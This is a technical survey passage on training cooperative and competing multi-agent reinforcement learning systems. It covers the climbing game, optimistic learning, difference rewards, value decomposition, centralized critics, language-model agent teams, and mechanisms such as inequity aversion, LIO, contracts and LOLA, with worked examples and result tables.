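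One can object that none of these results count against full alignment. With a team reward, the best joint policy for each agent is also the best for the group. If agents with identical goals end up with four cleaners when two would be enough, they have failed to find behaviour that all of them would prefer. A better learning algorithm would find it, and partial sharing only compensates for a poor algorithm.

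Much of the evidence supports this objection. In Clean Up, the better division of work would have raised every agent's reward under full sharing, so something other than incentives ruled it out. In Overcooked, agents did far better when they received individual guidance in addition to the same shared task reward. OpenAI Five reached full sharing successfully, but it averaged each update over 1 to 3 million time steps, compared with 16,000 to 100,000 in the credo experiments. Such large batches can average out much of the noise that teammates add.

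The harm from sharing reward also varies with the task. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a team reward did badly in Clean Up but did no harm in Commons Harvest or Coins. If close alignment were harmful in itself, it should have lowered returns in all three.

In Clean Up, on the other hand, sharing reward within pairs still clearly beat sharing it among all six agents when Radke and Tilbury used a newer version of the training software and trained for twice as long. Both studies used the same underlying algorithm, though, so this shows only that more training of the same kind wasn't enough to remove the loss from sharing among all six.

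Two experiments could help settle the question. In the first, agents that fully share their rewards would start with the policies of a group that has two cleaners and four pickers. If they kept that division, the difficulty would lie in finding it rather than maintaining it. The second would keep the team reward but use a method that isolates each agent's contribution, such as difference rewards or value decomposition. If the group then earned as much reward as the best partially sharing group, the designer could fully align the agents' goals without losing performance.

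Better learning would not always help the group, however. In the prisoner's dilemma with teams, agents cooperated with outsiders even though defecting would have earned their own team more reward. A more capable learner could discover this and defect. Partial sharing that works only because agents miss a more rewarding strategy may therefore fail when the designer improves the algorithm, whereas a full team reward leaves no such strategy to find.

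## Training agents that share one goal

Agents that each receive the full team reward can still settle on a poor joint action, follow mismatched conventions, or keep responding to behavior a partner has since changed. Most training methods for such teams try to estimate how much each agent's action contributed to the reward. This helps with credit assignment, but even an agent with an exact estimate may avoid the best joint action, because its part in that action fails whenever a partner does something else.

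### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied this failure in the climbing game. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents do best when both choose A. But if agent 2 starts by choosing at random, agent 1 earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Against a random agent 1, agent 2 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Both agents therefore come to choose C, where they earn 5.

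From there their rewards rise, but not to the maximum. Once agent 1 nearly always chooses C, agent 2 earns 6 instead of 5 by switching to B. Agent 1 then earns 7 instead of 6 by switching to B as well. Now they are stuck, because if only one of them tries A, both lose 30. If agent 2 mixes only A and B, agent 1 gains by choosing A only when agent 2 chooses A in more than 36/47 of rounds, or about 77%.

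Two learners followed this path in Claus and Boutilier's experiment. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a. After receiving a reward r for action a, the agent changes Q(a) to Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)), where the learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. Over time, the agents explored less, choosing the action with the highest estimate more often.

This failure is known as relative overgeneralization. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as a case where a worse equilibrium looks better because each of its actions does better on average against arbitrary actions by the partner. The stag hunters' drift towards hare shows that this can happen without a penalty as large as 30.

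The problem can also get worse as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version without penalties, in which n agents receive a reward of n if all choose the best of three actions, zero if only some do, and n/2 if none does. When partners choose at random, the average reward for either of the other two, safe actions is 2ⁿ⁻² times that for the best one. The averages are equal with two agents, but with six the safe actions look 16 times as good.

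Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint action learners, which observe both agents' actions and estimate the value of every combination. Such an agent can learn that A with A is worth 11, but it weights each combination by how often its partner has chosen the partner's action in it, which gives nearly the same averages as before. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium if exploration fades in the right way, but this may not be the best one.

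### Equal conventions and changing partners

Some games have several best outcomes, and the agents must agree on one. In the pure coordination game, where any match earns 10, Claus and Boutilier's learners soon matched their choices, and each convention emerged in about half of the trials. Small chance differences early on were enough to lead both agents to the same choice. But two agents from separate runs would choose differently about half the time, even though each had learned to coordinate perfectly with its own partner.

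Their penalty game combines this problem with relative overgeneralization. The agents earn 10 if both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, they receive a penalty k, and every other combination earns 0. With a partner who picks each action equally often, B has the highest expected payoff whenever k is below −8. In the experiments, larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach either of the outcomes worth 10.

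Old experience also becomes misleading when a partner changes its behaviour. Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game chooses C for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to B. If agent 1 predicts agent 2's next choice from all its past choices, agent 1 will prefer B to C only once more than 5/6 of those choices are B, which takes over 500 rounds after the switch. Claus and Boutilier reported that counting only recent rounds helped in early tests.

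### Optimistic learning

An optimistic learner gives more weight to an action's best possible reward than to its average reward so far. In the climbing game, if agent 1 judges each action by its best case, A is worth 11, B 7 and C 6, so it chooses A, and agent 2 does the same.

Optimism can fail when there are several best outcomes. Claus and Boutilier tried three forms of it in the penalty game with k = −10. Purely optimistic agents did badly because actions A and C looked equally good and nothing helped the agents choose the same one. Agents that multiplied the best case by the estimated chance that the partner would match it reached a best outcome every time. Agents that averaged the best case with the ordinary estimate also reached one every time, and they lost less reward while learning.

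These rules require an agent to see its partner's actions. An independent learner can be optimistic by using two learning rates, α for rewards above its current estimate and a smaller β for rewards below it. With a random partner and β = α/10, the estimate for A settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

11 − Q = 0.1[(Q + 30) + Q].

This gives Q ≈ 6.7 for A, against 3.3 for B and 5.4 for C, so agent 1 now prefers A. In this example, it does so as long as β is less than a seventh of α. At β = 0, the estimate never falls, and the agent remembers only the highest reward from each action. In another approach, agents ignore most low rewards early in training, when their partners are still exploring, and fewer later.

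An independent learner can't tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake or from bad luck. If an action randomly gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, its average reward is −2.5, but an agent that remembers only the highest reward values it at 20.

Optimism can also help modern algorithms. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds an optimistic update to MAPPO, a widely used method described below. In a repeated climbing game, the optimistic version reached the best outcome and earned 275, while three other methods earned between 150 and 175. If each episode has 25 rounds, as in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), a total of 275 means earning the maximum of 11 in every round, and 175 means earning 7 in every round, the reward when both agents choose B. The game is still used as a test, for example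 in *QSIM* (2026).

### Difference rewards

A difference reward tells an agent how much it added to the team's result. If G(z) is the team's reward in situation z, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i, the agent receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Suppose three agents have to cover landmarks X, Y and Z, and the team earns 1 for each covered landmark. Agents 1 and 2 are both at X, and agent 3 is at Y. A team reward gives each agent 2. The table shows what each agent gets under difference rewards.

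| Situation | Team reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 at X, agent 3 at Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 moves to Z | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents 1 and 2 both move to Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without agent 1, agent 2 would still cover X, so agent 1 adds nothing. Moving to Z raises agent 1's difference reward from 0 to 1, the same increase as in the team reward. In general, a change in agent i's action changes both rewards equally, because G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on that action. The difference reward therefore has a factoredness of 1, like the team reward, but it removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

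In the bottom row, difference rewards give agents 1 and 2 the same incentive to leave X, but if both go to Z, they are no better off. They still need a convention for who moves.

Relative overgeneralization also remains a problem. A common version of the difference reward compares an agent's action with a fixed default action. If C is agent 1's default in the climbing game and agent 2 chooses at random, the comparison subtracts an average of 3.7 from the reward for each of agent 1's actions. The average rewards become −10 for A, −11.3 for B and 0 for C, so their order does not change. Better credit assignment helps an agent measure the average effect of an action, but in this game that average misleads it.

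The method also needs a way to calculate what the team's reward would be without each agent. This is easy for landmarks, but in a long task it may mean rerunning the simulation once for every agent.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition splits an estimate of the team's return into one value per agent. Training works as follows.

1. Each agent's network uses that agent's observations to estimate a value Qᵢ for each of its actions.
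2. A mixing function combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value, Q_tot.
3. The algorithm compares Q_tot with the team reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and uses the error to adjust every agent's network.
4. After training, each agent simply takes the action with its highest Qᵢ. The mixing function is no longer needed.

The last step gives the best joint action only if each agent's separate choice is its part of that joint action:

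argmax Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ)).

Researchers call this the Individual-Global-Max condition. *SACHI* (2026) describes two standard ways of meeting it. VDN adds the agents' values to get the team value. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team value (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0), and the combination can depend on the state of the environment.

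Both restrictions rule out the payoffs of many games. If all nine outcomes of the climbing game are equally common in training, the best additive fit assigns −9.2 to both agents choosing A, where the true payoff is 11, and 8.8 to both choosing C, where the true payoff is 5. Under VDN, both agents then choose C, even though they learned from a shared team value.

QMIX is more flexible, but it can't represent a game in which an agent's better action depends on what its partner does, such as when two robots meet at a narrow doorway.

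| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |

The team does better if robot 1 goes when robot 2 waits, and waits when robot 2 goes. QMIX has to rank robot 1's two actions the same way in both cases, so it cannot reproduce the table. If all four outcomes count equally, its closest fit gives −10 to a collision and 2/3 to each of the other outcomes. The robots learn to avoid colliding, but not that exactly one of them should go.

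The problem is the mixing function, not the condition itself. The agents could meet the condition in the climbing game if both gave A the highest value. QTRAN and QPLEX can represent more kinds of game than QMIX, but they are more complex.

### Counterfactual and centralized critics

Other methods train each policy directly and use a critic to judge how well an action turned out. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares the action with what the same agent would have achieved on average by following its current policy:

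Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ and the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed. Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to choose X or Z while agent 2 goes to X and agent 3 to Y. The team earns 2 or 3, so the average is 2.5. Choosing X scores −0.5, and choosing Z scores +0.5. The calculation resembles a difference reward, but the critic predicts the alternatives, so nobody has to run them. If the critic is inaccurate, the credit is too.

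MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) uses a simpler comparison, between how well the team does and the return its centralized critic predicts from the current situation. If the team does better than predicted, the actions it took become more likely. With a shared reward, all the agents get roughly the same feedback. MAPPO also limits how much each update can change a policy, so an agent's partners change more gradually. Independent PPO (IPPO) works the same way, except that each agent has its own critic, which uses only that agent's observations.

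A centralized critic alone doesn't overcome relative overgeneralization. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game, such a critic changes the agents' policies the same way, on average, as separate critics do. The critic may correctly estimate that both agents choosing A is worth 11, but agent 1's update weights this value by how often agent 2 currently chooses A.

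### Rewarding predictable behaviour

*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for expectation alignment, addresses the problem of deciding which agent goes where by adding a reward for behaving as nearby teammates would expect. If an agent heads for the landmark that its teammates expect it to take, they can safely look for another one.

Each agent learns a model f that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Agent i's extra reward is then

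−(1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ ‖o′ − f(o, aᵢ)‖,

where N(i) contains the agents within view, including i itself, o is the part of the current observation that i and j share, and o′ is what follows. The reward is highest when the prediction errors are smallest. Agent i can't access its neighbours' models, so it uses its own as a stand-in. The designer adds this reward, with a small weight, to the reward from the task. In competitive tasks, a variant rewards agents for being unpredictable to their opponents.

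Ma and colleagues tested ELIGN on five tasks in a simple two-dimensional world and one football task. Agents saw only their surroundings and learned without a centralized critic. The baselines used the task reward either alone or with a curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for situations they predict badly. The table shows the best baseline and the best ELIGN variant for each task, with standard errors over five training runs in brackets.

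| Task | Best baseline | Best ELIGN variant |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, 3 agents | 139 (14) | 156 (5) |
| Reaching goals, 4 agents of two kinds | 286 (10) | 312 (11) |
| Hiding the goal from an opponent | 93.6 (8.6) | 101.7 (6.3) |
| Escaping two pursuers | −3.6 (1.8) | −2.5 (1.7) |
| Keeping two opponents from a goal | 11.9 (2.9) | 19.5 (5.1) |
| Football, three attackers | 0.024 (0.004) | 0.025 (0.001) |

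ELIGN led in all six tasks, but each gain was less than twice its standard error. With six agents of two kinds, a curiosity reward did better than ELIGN, scoring 703 to 647. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents with different speeds and sizes are harder to predict.

The evidence that ELIGN helps agents divide work is more direct. When agents started at equal distances from all the goals, those trained with ELIGN spread out, while those trained without it headed for the same goal. It is less clear that this comes from matching teammates' expectations. The model receives the agent's action as an input, so it measures whether the action's effect is predictable, not whether a teammate would have expected the agent to choose that action. The variant that did best in the three-agent task used only the agent's own expectations.

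### Which methods lead now

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) compared eleven algorithms on tasks with no opponents. MAPPO, QPLEX, CDS and MAA2C gave the most consistent results. CDS builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently from one another, while MAA2C is a simpler relative of MAPPO. The table shows some of the mean returns.

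| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8×8 grid | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30×30 grid | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Covering landmarks, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 | −1,177 |
| Covering landmarks, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,249 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0 | 87 | 287 | 280 | 0.2 |
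| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300 | 0 | 488 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

QPLEX was the best at covering landmarks with four agents but by far the worst of these five methods with eight. Value decomposition also did poorly in the larger foraging task, although that task had a larger grid as well as more agents. COMA gives the most individual credit of the methods in the table, but it had some of the lowest scores overall. MAPPO and MAA2C did much better while giving every agent nearly the same feedback, so precise credit is of little use if it is based on poor estimates.

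No algorithm learned a useful policy in Coordination Ring. However, agents trained with the generated reward programs described earlier succeeded in a kitchen of the same name, so current training methods can solve the task.

These rankings depend heavily on the task. In the combat simulator *TABX* (2026), MAPPO and IPPO were both strong in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them despite having no centralized critic. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found a much larger gap in a warehouse with four robots, where IPPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. MAPPO's robots rarely blocked one another, mainly because they did little. Yet Papadopoulos and colleagues reported a MAPPO return of 4.14 in a harder version of this warehouse after the same number of training steps, so implementation details probably matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

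A team can also succeed at its task while coordinating badly. In another task, Cardei and colleagues had five agents choose among twelve jobs. If several chose the same job, the nearest agent took it and the others lost a turn. A penalty for each lost turn reduced these conflicts by 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, but many remained. The task return changed by less than 0.4%, so the team reward gave the agents little reason to avoid conflicts.

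Agents can also score high on a benchmark without the skills it is supposed to test. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios where each agent sees only part of the environment. In more than half of the scenarios, agents without memory did as well as agents with it.

### Teams of language-model agents

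In a team of language-model agents, each action can be a whole message, and the reward often comes only when the task is finished. Many methods give every agent the same reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one such method does not address free-riding. It also covers a method that estimates each agent's Shapley value, the average amount the agent adds when it joins different subsets of the team.

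In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure a message's contribution by running alternative messages in its place. Their method, C3, requires a complete record of what later agents read.

1. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message and samples several alternative messages.
2. It lets the rest of the team finish the task several times from each alternative.
3. It scores each message by its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

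If one plan leads to correct answers in three of four runs and another in one of four, their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. COMA uses its critic to predict this comparison.

Chen and colleagues trained a team of two agents, one that planned a solution to a mathematics problem and one that wrote it out. On the MATH500 benchmark, the team scored 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% with MAPPO. The three methods tied or nearly tied on easier problems. C3 also needed less text, because two plans with four solutions each take 10 messages, while eight complete runs take 16.

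The training results cover only two agents, and C3 ranked messages much less consistently in a longer chain. Chen and colleagues compared its rankings of alternative opening messages from two halves of its runs. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the first message had too little effect on the final answer for C3 to rank the alternatives reliably.

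In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained much larger teams without any individual credit. A lead agent could hire up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board. All the agents ran on the same model. For each task, the algorithm compared the total rewards of 16 attempts and reinforced everything the agents wrote in the better ones. A deadline gave the agents a reason to divide the work, because a shared reward alone does not favor eight agents working in parallel over one agent doing everything slowly.

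The table shows scores after training, in percent. The last two columns show scores for one agent allowed as much output as the eight-hire team, and for eight agents that work separately before one of their answers is selected.

| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, equal output | 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
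| JobBench, professional work | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal, search | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard), coding | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The team with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. Most of this gain came from doing more work, since a single agent with equal output achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average. The team's main advantage was speed, as it took about a third as long as the single agent with equal output.

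On both coding benchmarks, eight agents did worse than one. On Terminal-Bench, eight agents that never communicated also beat eight that did by 7.8 points, which suggests that working together hurt performance. But a single agent also did worse when it had to keep working, so poor coordination may not explain the whole loss. The evidence from SWE-Bench Pro is weaker. Its scores are all multiples of 1/51, so there may have been only 51 tasks, in which case the drop from 27.5% to 23.5% is a difference of two tasks.

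Zarov and colleagues also put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation. Each did worse with eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Training on a shared reward may have taught Avalon-M1 to coordinate, or only to use the message board and hiring tools, which the other two models had never been trained with.

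## Training agents whose goals conflict

When agents have different goals, better learning doesn't always help the group, because an agent may learn to gain at the others' expense. Reward exchange can remove the conflict, but somebody has to impose it on every agent. Other methods start from self-interested agents and change their reward functions, let them give rewards to one another, or change how they learn.

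### What self-interested learners do

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners in two games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but while one agent is out, the other can collect all the apples.

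After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples regrew slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples regrew faster than one agent could pick them, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily had no reason to attack.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. A larger bonus for group capture and a larger radius both led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

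Leibo and colleagues also matched policies trained under different conditions against each other and put the returns in payoff tables. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show how hard a behaviour is to learn, so peaceful behaviour by weak learners is poor evidence that stronger ones will also be peaceful.

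In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents have nothing to gain by cooperating. Each can use minimax play, choosing the policy with the best worst case. In matching pennies, agent 1 wins 1 if both agents show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. If it shows heads with probability p, an opponent that knows p can hold it to −|2p − 1| on average, so p = 1/2 is safest and guarantees an average of 0. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary gradient learners on a repeated version of the game 50 times. The learners never settled on this policy and drifted towards nearly fixed choices, which an opponent can easily exploit. With three or more agents, a zero-sum game can reward cooperation, because two agents can gain at the expense of a third.

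### Penalties for unequal rewards

One way to encourage cooperation is to give agents social preferences. Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, a model from behavioural economics in which unequal rewards reduce an agent's utility:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

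In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the other gets −1, so its utility is 5 − 6β. Cooperating gives it 4, which is at least as good if β is 1/6 or more. Against a defector, cooperating gives −1 − 6α, while defecting gives 0. With β that high, the guilt term turns the game into a kind of stag hunt, in which each agent should cooperate only if the other does. The envy term only makes cooperating alone worse.

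In a Markov game, agents may earn their rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which rewards count for less the older they are. In Clean Up, the envy term didn't help, but groups of five agents with the guilt term earned far more than ordinary learners, and two of the five consistently cleaned.

In Harvest, the envy term worked better because agents could fine one another. Each fine reduced the reward of the agent that imposed it by 1 and the reward of its target by 50. One agent with the envy term was enough to stop the other four from overharvesting, but the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

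When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties help with credit assignment by giving an agent immediate feedback on behaviour whose harm to the group appears only later.

Inequity aversion requires each agent to observe the others' rewards. Agents with the guilt term are also easy to exploit, because an agent without it can keep picking apples while they clean. Hughes and colleagues found that the guilt term worked only if a large part of the group had it.

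### Gifts and learned payments

Gifting lets an agent give some of its reward to another. It doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a single round, because a gift reduces the giver's reward and the recipient owes nothing in return. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that gifting doesn't change how agents behave in the equilibria of one-shot games. But in a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and gifting lets learners reach it from more starting points. How much gifting helps depends on how risky cooperation is.

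Ordinary reinforcement learning is also badly suited to learning when to reward other agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that such a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes. But the giver's learning algorithm credits an action only with rewards the giver receives in the same episode. The paper's method, LIO, gives each agent a separate incentive function, which sets how much it rewards each of the others based on what they do.

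1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and payments.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, counting payments as part of its reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the environment in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

The last step uses the chain rule. If η are the parameters of the incentive function and θ̂ are the recipient's policy parameters after its update, the gradient of the giver's environmental reward J is

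∇_η J = (∇_η θ̂)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ J.

The first factor measures how payments changed what the recipient learned, and the second how that change affected the giver.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in the Escape Room, where an agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, each taking a penalty of 1. Ordinary learners either stayed put or all went for the door. LIO agents came close to the highest possible total reward, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Agents that treated giving rewards as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

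In Clean Up with two agents, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a central controller. The incentive function also lost some of what it had learned. Late in training, it rewarded a test agent for firing the cleaning beam and missing, probably because the cleaner it was trained with no longer missed.

LIO needs to know how the other agents learn, and it needs their observations, actions, rewards, and policy parameters or a model of those parameters. The penalty for giving an incentive affects only the incentive function and not the giver's policy, so incentives are not strict transfers of reward. Recipients cannot refuse an incentive, and a giver can use this to exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent defected while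 rewarding the learner for cooperating.

### Contracts

Unlike a gift, a contract sets payments that the agents agree on before they act and that depend on what they do. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that any other agent can veto. Once all accept, the payments are automatic, but each agent still chooses its own actions.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, with 2 then subtracted from every payoff. Under the contract, a defector transfers 1.5 to the other agent, so the transfers cancel if both defect.

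| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects, agent 2 cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and any payment larger than what an agent loses by cooperating has the same effect. Both agents have reason to accept the contract, since rejecting it leads to mutual defection.

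Christoffersen and colleagues proved more generally that, in games where agents see the full state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward if the available contracts are rich enough. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. The agent proposing the contract can keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

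Learning which contracts to accept is hard because an agent must know how everyone will behave under each one. MOCA, a training method, therefore spends most of its time on randomly chosen contracts, so that agents learn how to act under each contract and how much it is worth to them. It then holds that behaviour fixed and trains the agents to propose and accept contracts.

The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents. In Clean Up, Harvest and a traffic game with an ambulance, MOCA nearly always did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise total reward. In some cases it did far better, because the controller had to search a huge number of joint actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much space that selfish learners did best.

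Contracts require binding enforcement and a way to detect who did what. In these experiments, the designers chose the terms by hand, and the agents negotiated only the size of the payment. In Harvest, the contract charged agents for picking apples where few others grew nearby. The designers had already identified the harmful behaviour, which would be harder to do in an unfamiliar task. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest learning the terms as future work.

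### Shaping what the other agent learns

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule, rather than its rewards, so that the agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what the others learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, LOLA, in 2017. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed, while a LOLA agent also accounts for how θ₁ affects the second agent's update to θ₂.

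1. It predicts the other agent's next update, Δθ₂ = η∇_θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the assumed size of the learning step.
2. It considers its return after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇_θ₂V₁.
3. It differentiates through the predicted update, because Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁. This adds a term to the ordinary gradient:

η (∇_θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂.

The first factor is how much agent 1 gains from changes in agent 2's policy. The second is how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

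In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is zero. Agent 2 gains the same amount by defecting whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't influence what agent 2 learns. In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its behaviour depend on agent 2's last move.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x after agent 2 cooperates and y after it defects, while agent 2 always cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 then cooperates with probability y + q(x − y). For b = 5 and c = 1, ignoring discounting and the first round, the average rewards per round are

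V₁ = 5q − [y + q(x − y)],

V₂ = 5[y + q(x − y)] − q.

An ordinary learner in agent 1's place lowers both x and y, because cooperating reduces its reward either way. Agent 2 gains from cooperating only if x − y is more than 1/5. If x and y both start at 1/2 and fall together, agent 2 learns to defect as well.

LOLA's extra term is 5η(5 − x + y) for x and the negative of that for y. If x, y and q all start at 1/2 and η is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both x and y. The extra term adds 2.5 to the gradient for x and subtracts 2.5 from the gradient for y. Agent 1 so becomes more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates and less likely to after agent 2 defects, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once x − y exceeds 1/5, agent 2 learns to cooperate.

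In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 20.8% for ordinary gradient learners. The table shows average rewards per round, with the payoffs from the contract example but no contract. Second-order LOLA agents model their partner as a LOLA learner.

| Agent 1 and agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
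| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An ordinary learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its partner is an ordinary learner or uses LOLA. Second-order LOLA does worse against LOLA than LOLA does, so looking one step further ahead did not help to exploit it. The researchers did not test whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more broadly instead of following gradients. In matching pennies, LOLA reached the minimax policy in 98.8% of cases.

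LOLA assumes access to the other agent's parameters, rewards and learning method. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from observed behaviour in the Coins game, where each agent should leave coins of the other's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters.

Two LOLA agents also make wrong predictions about each other, because each assumes the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) addresses this inconsistency and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable solutions. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable update that has convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents a method whose result does not depend on how the policy is parameterized.

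### Advantage Alignment

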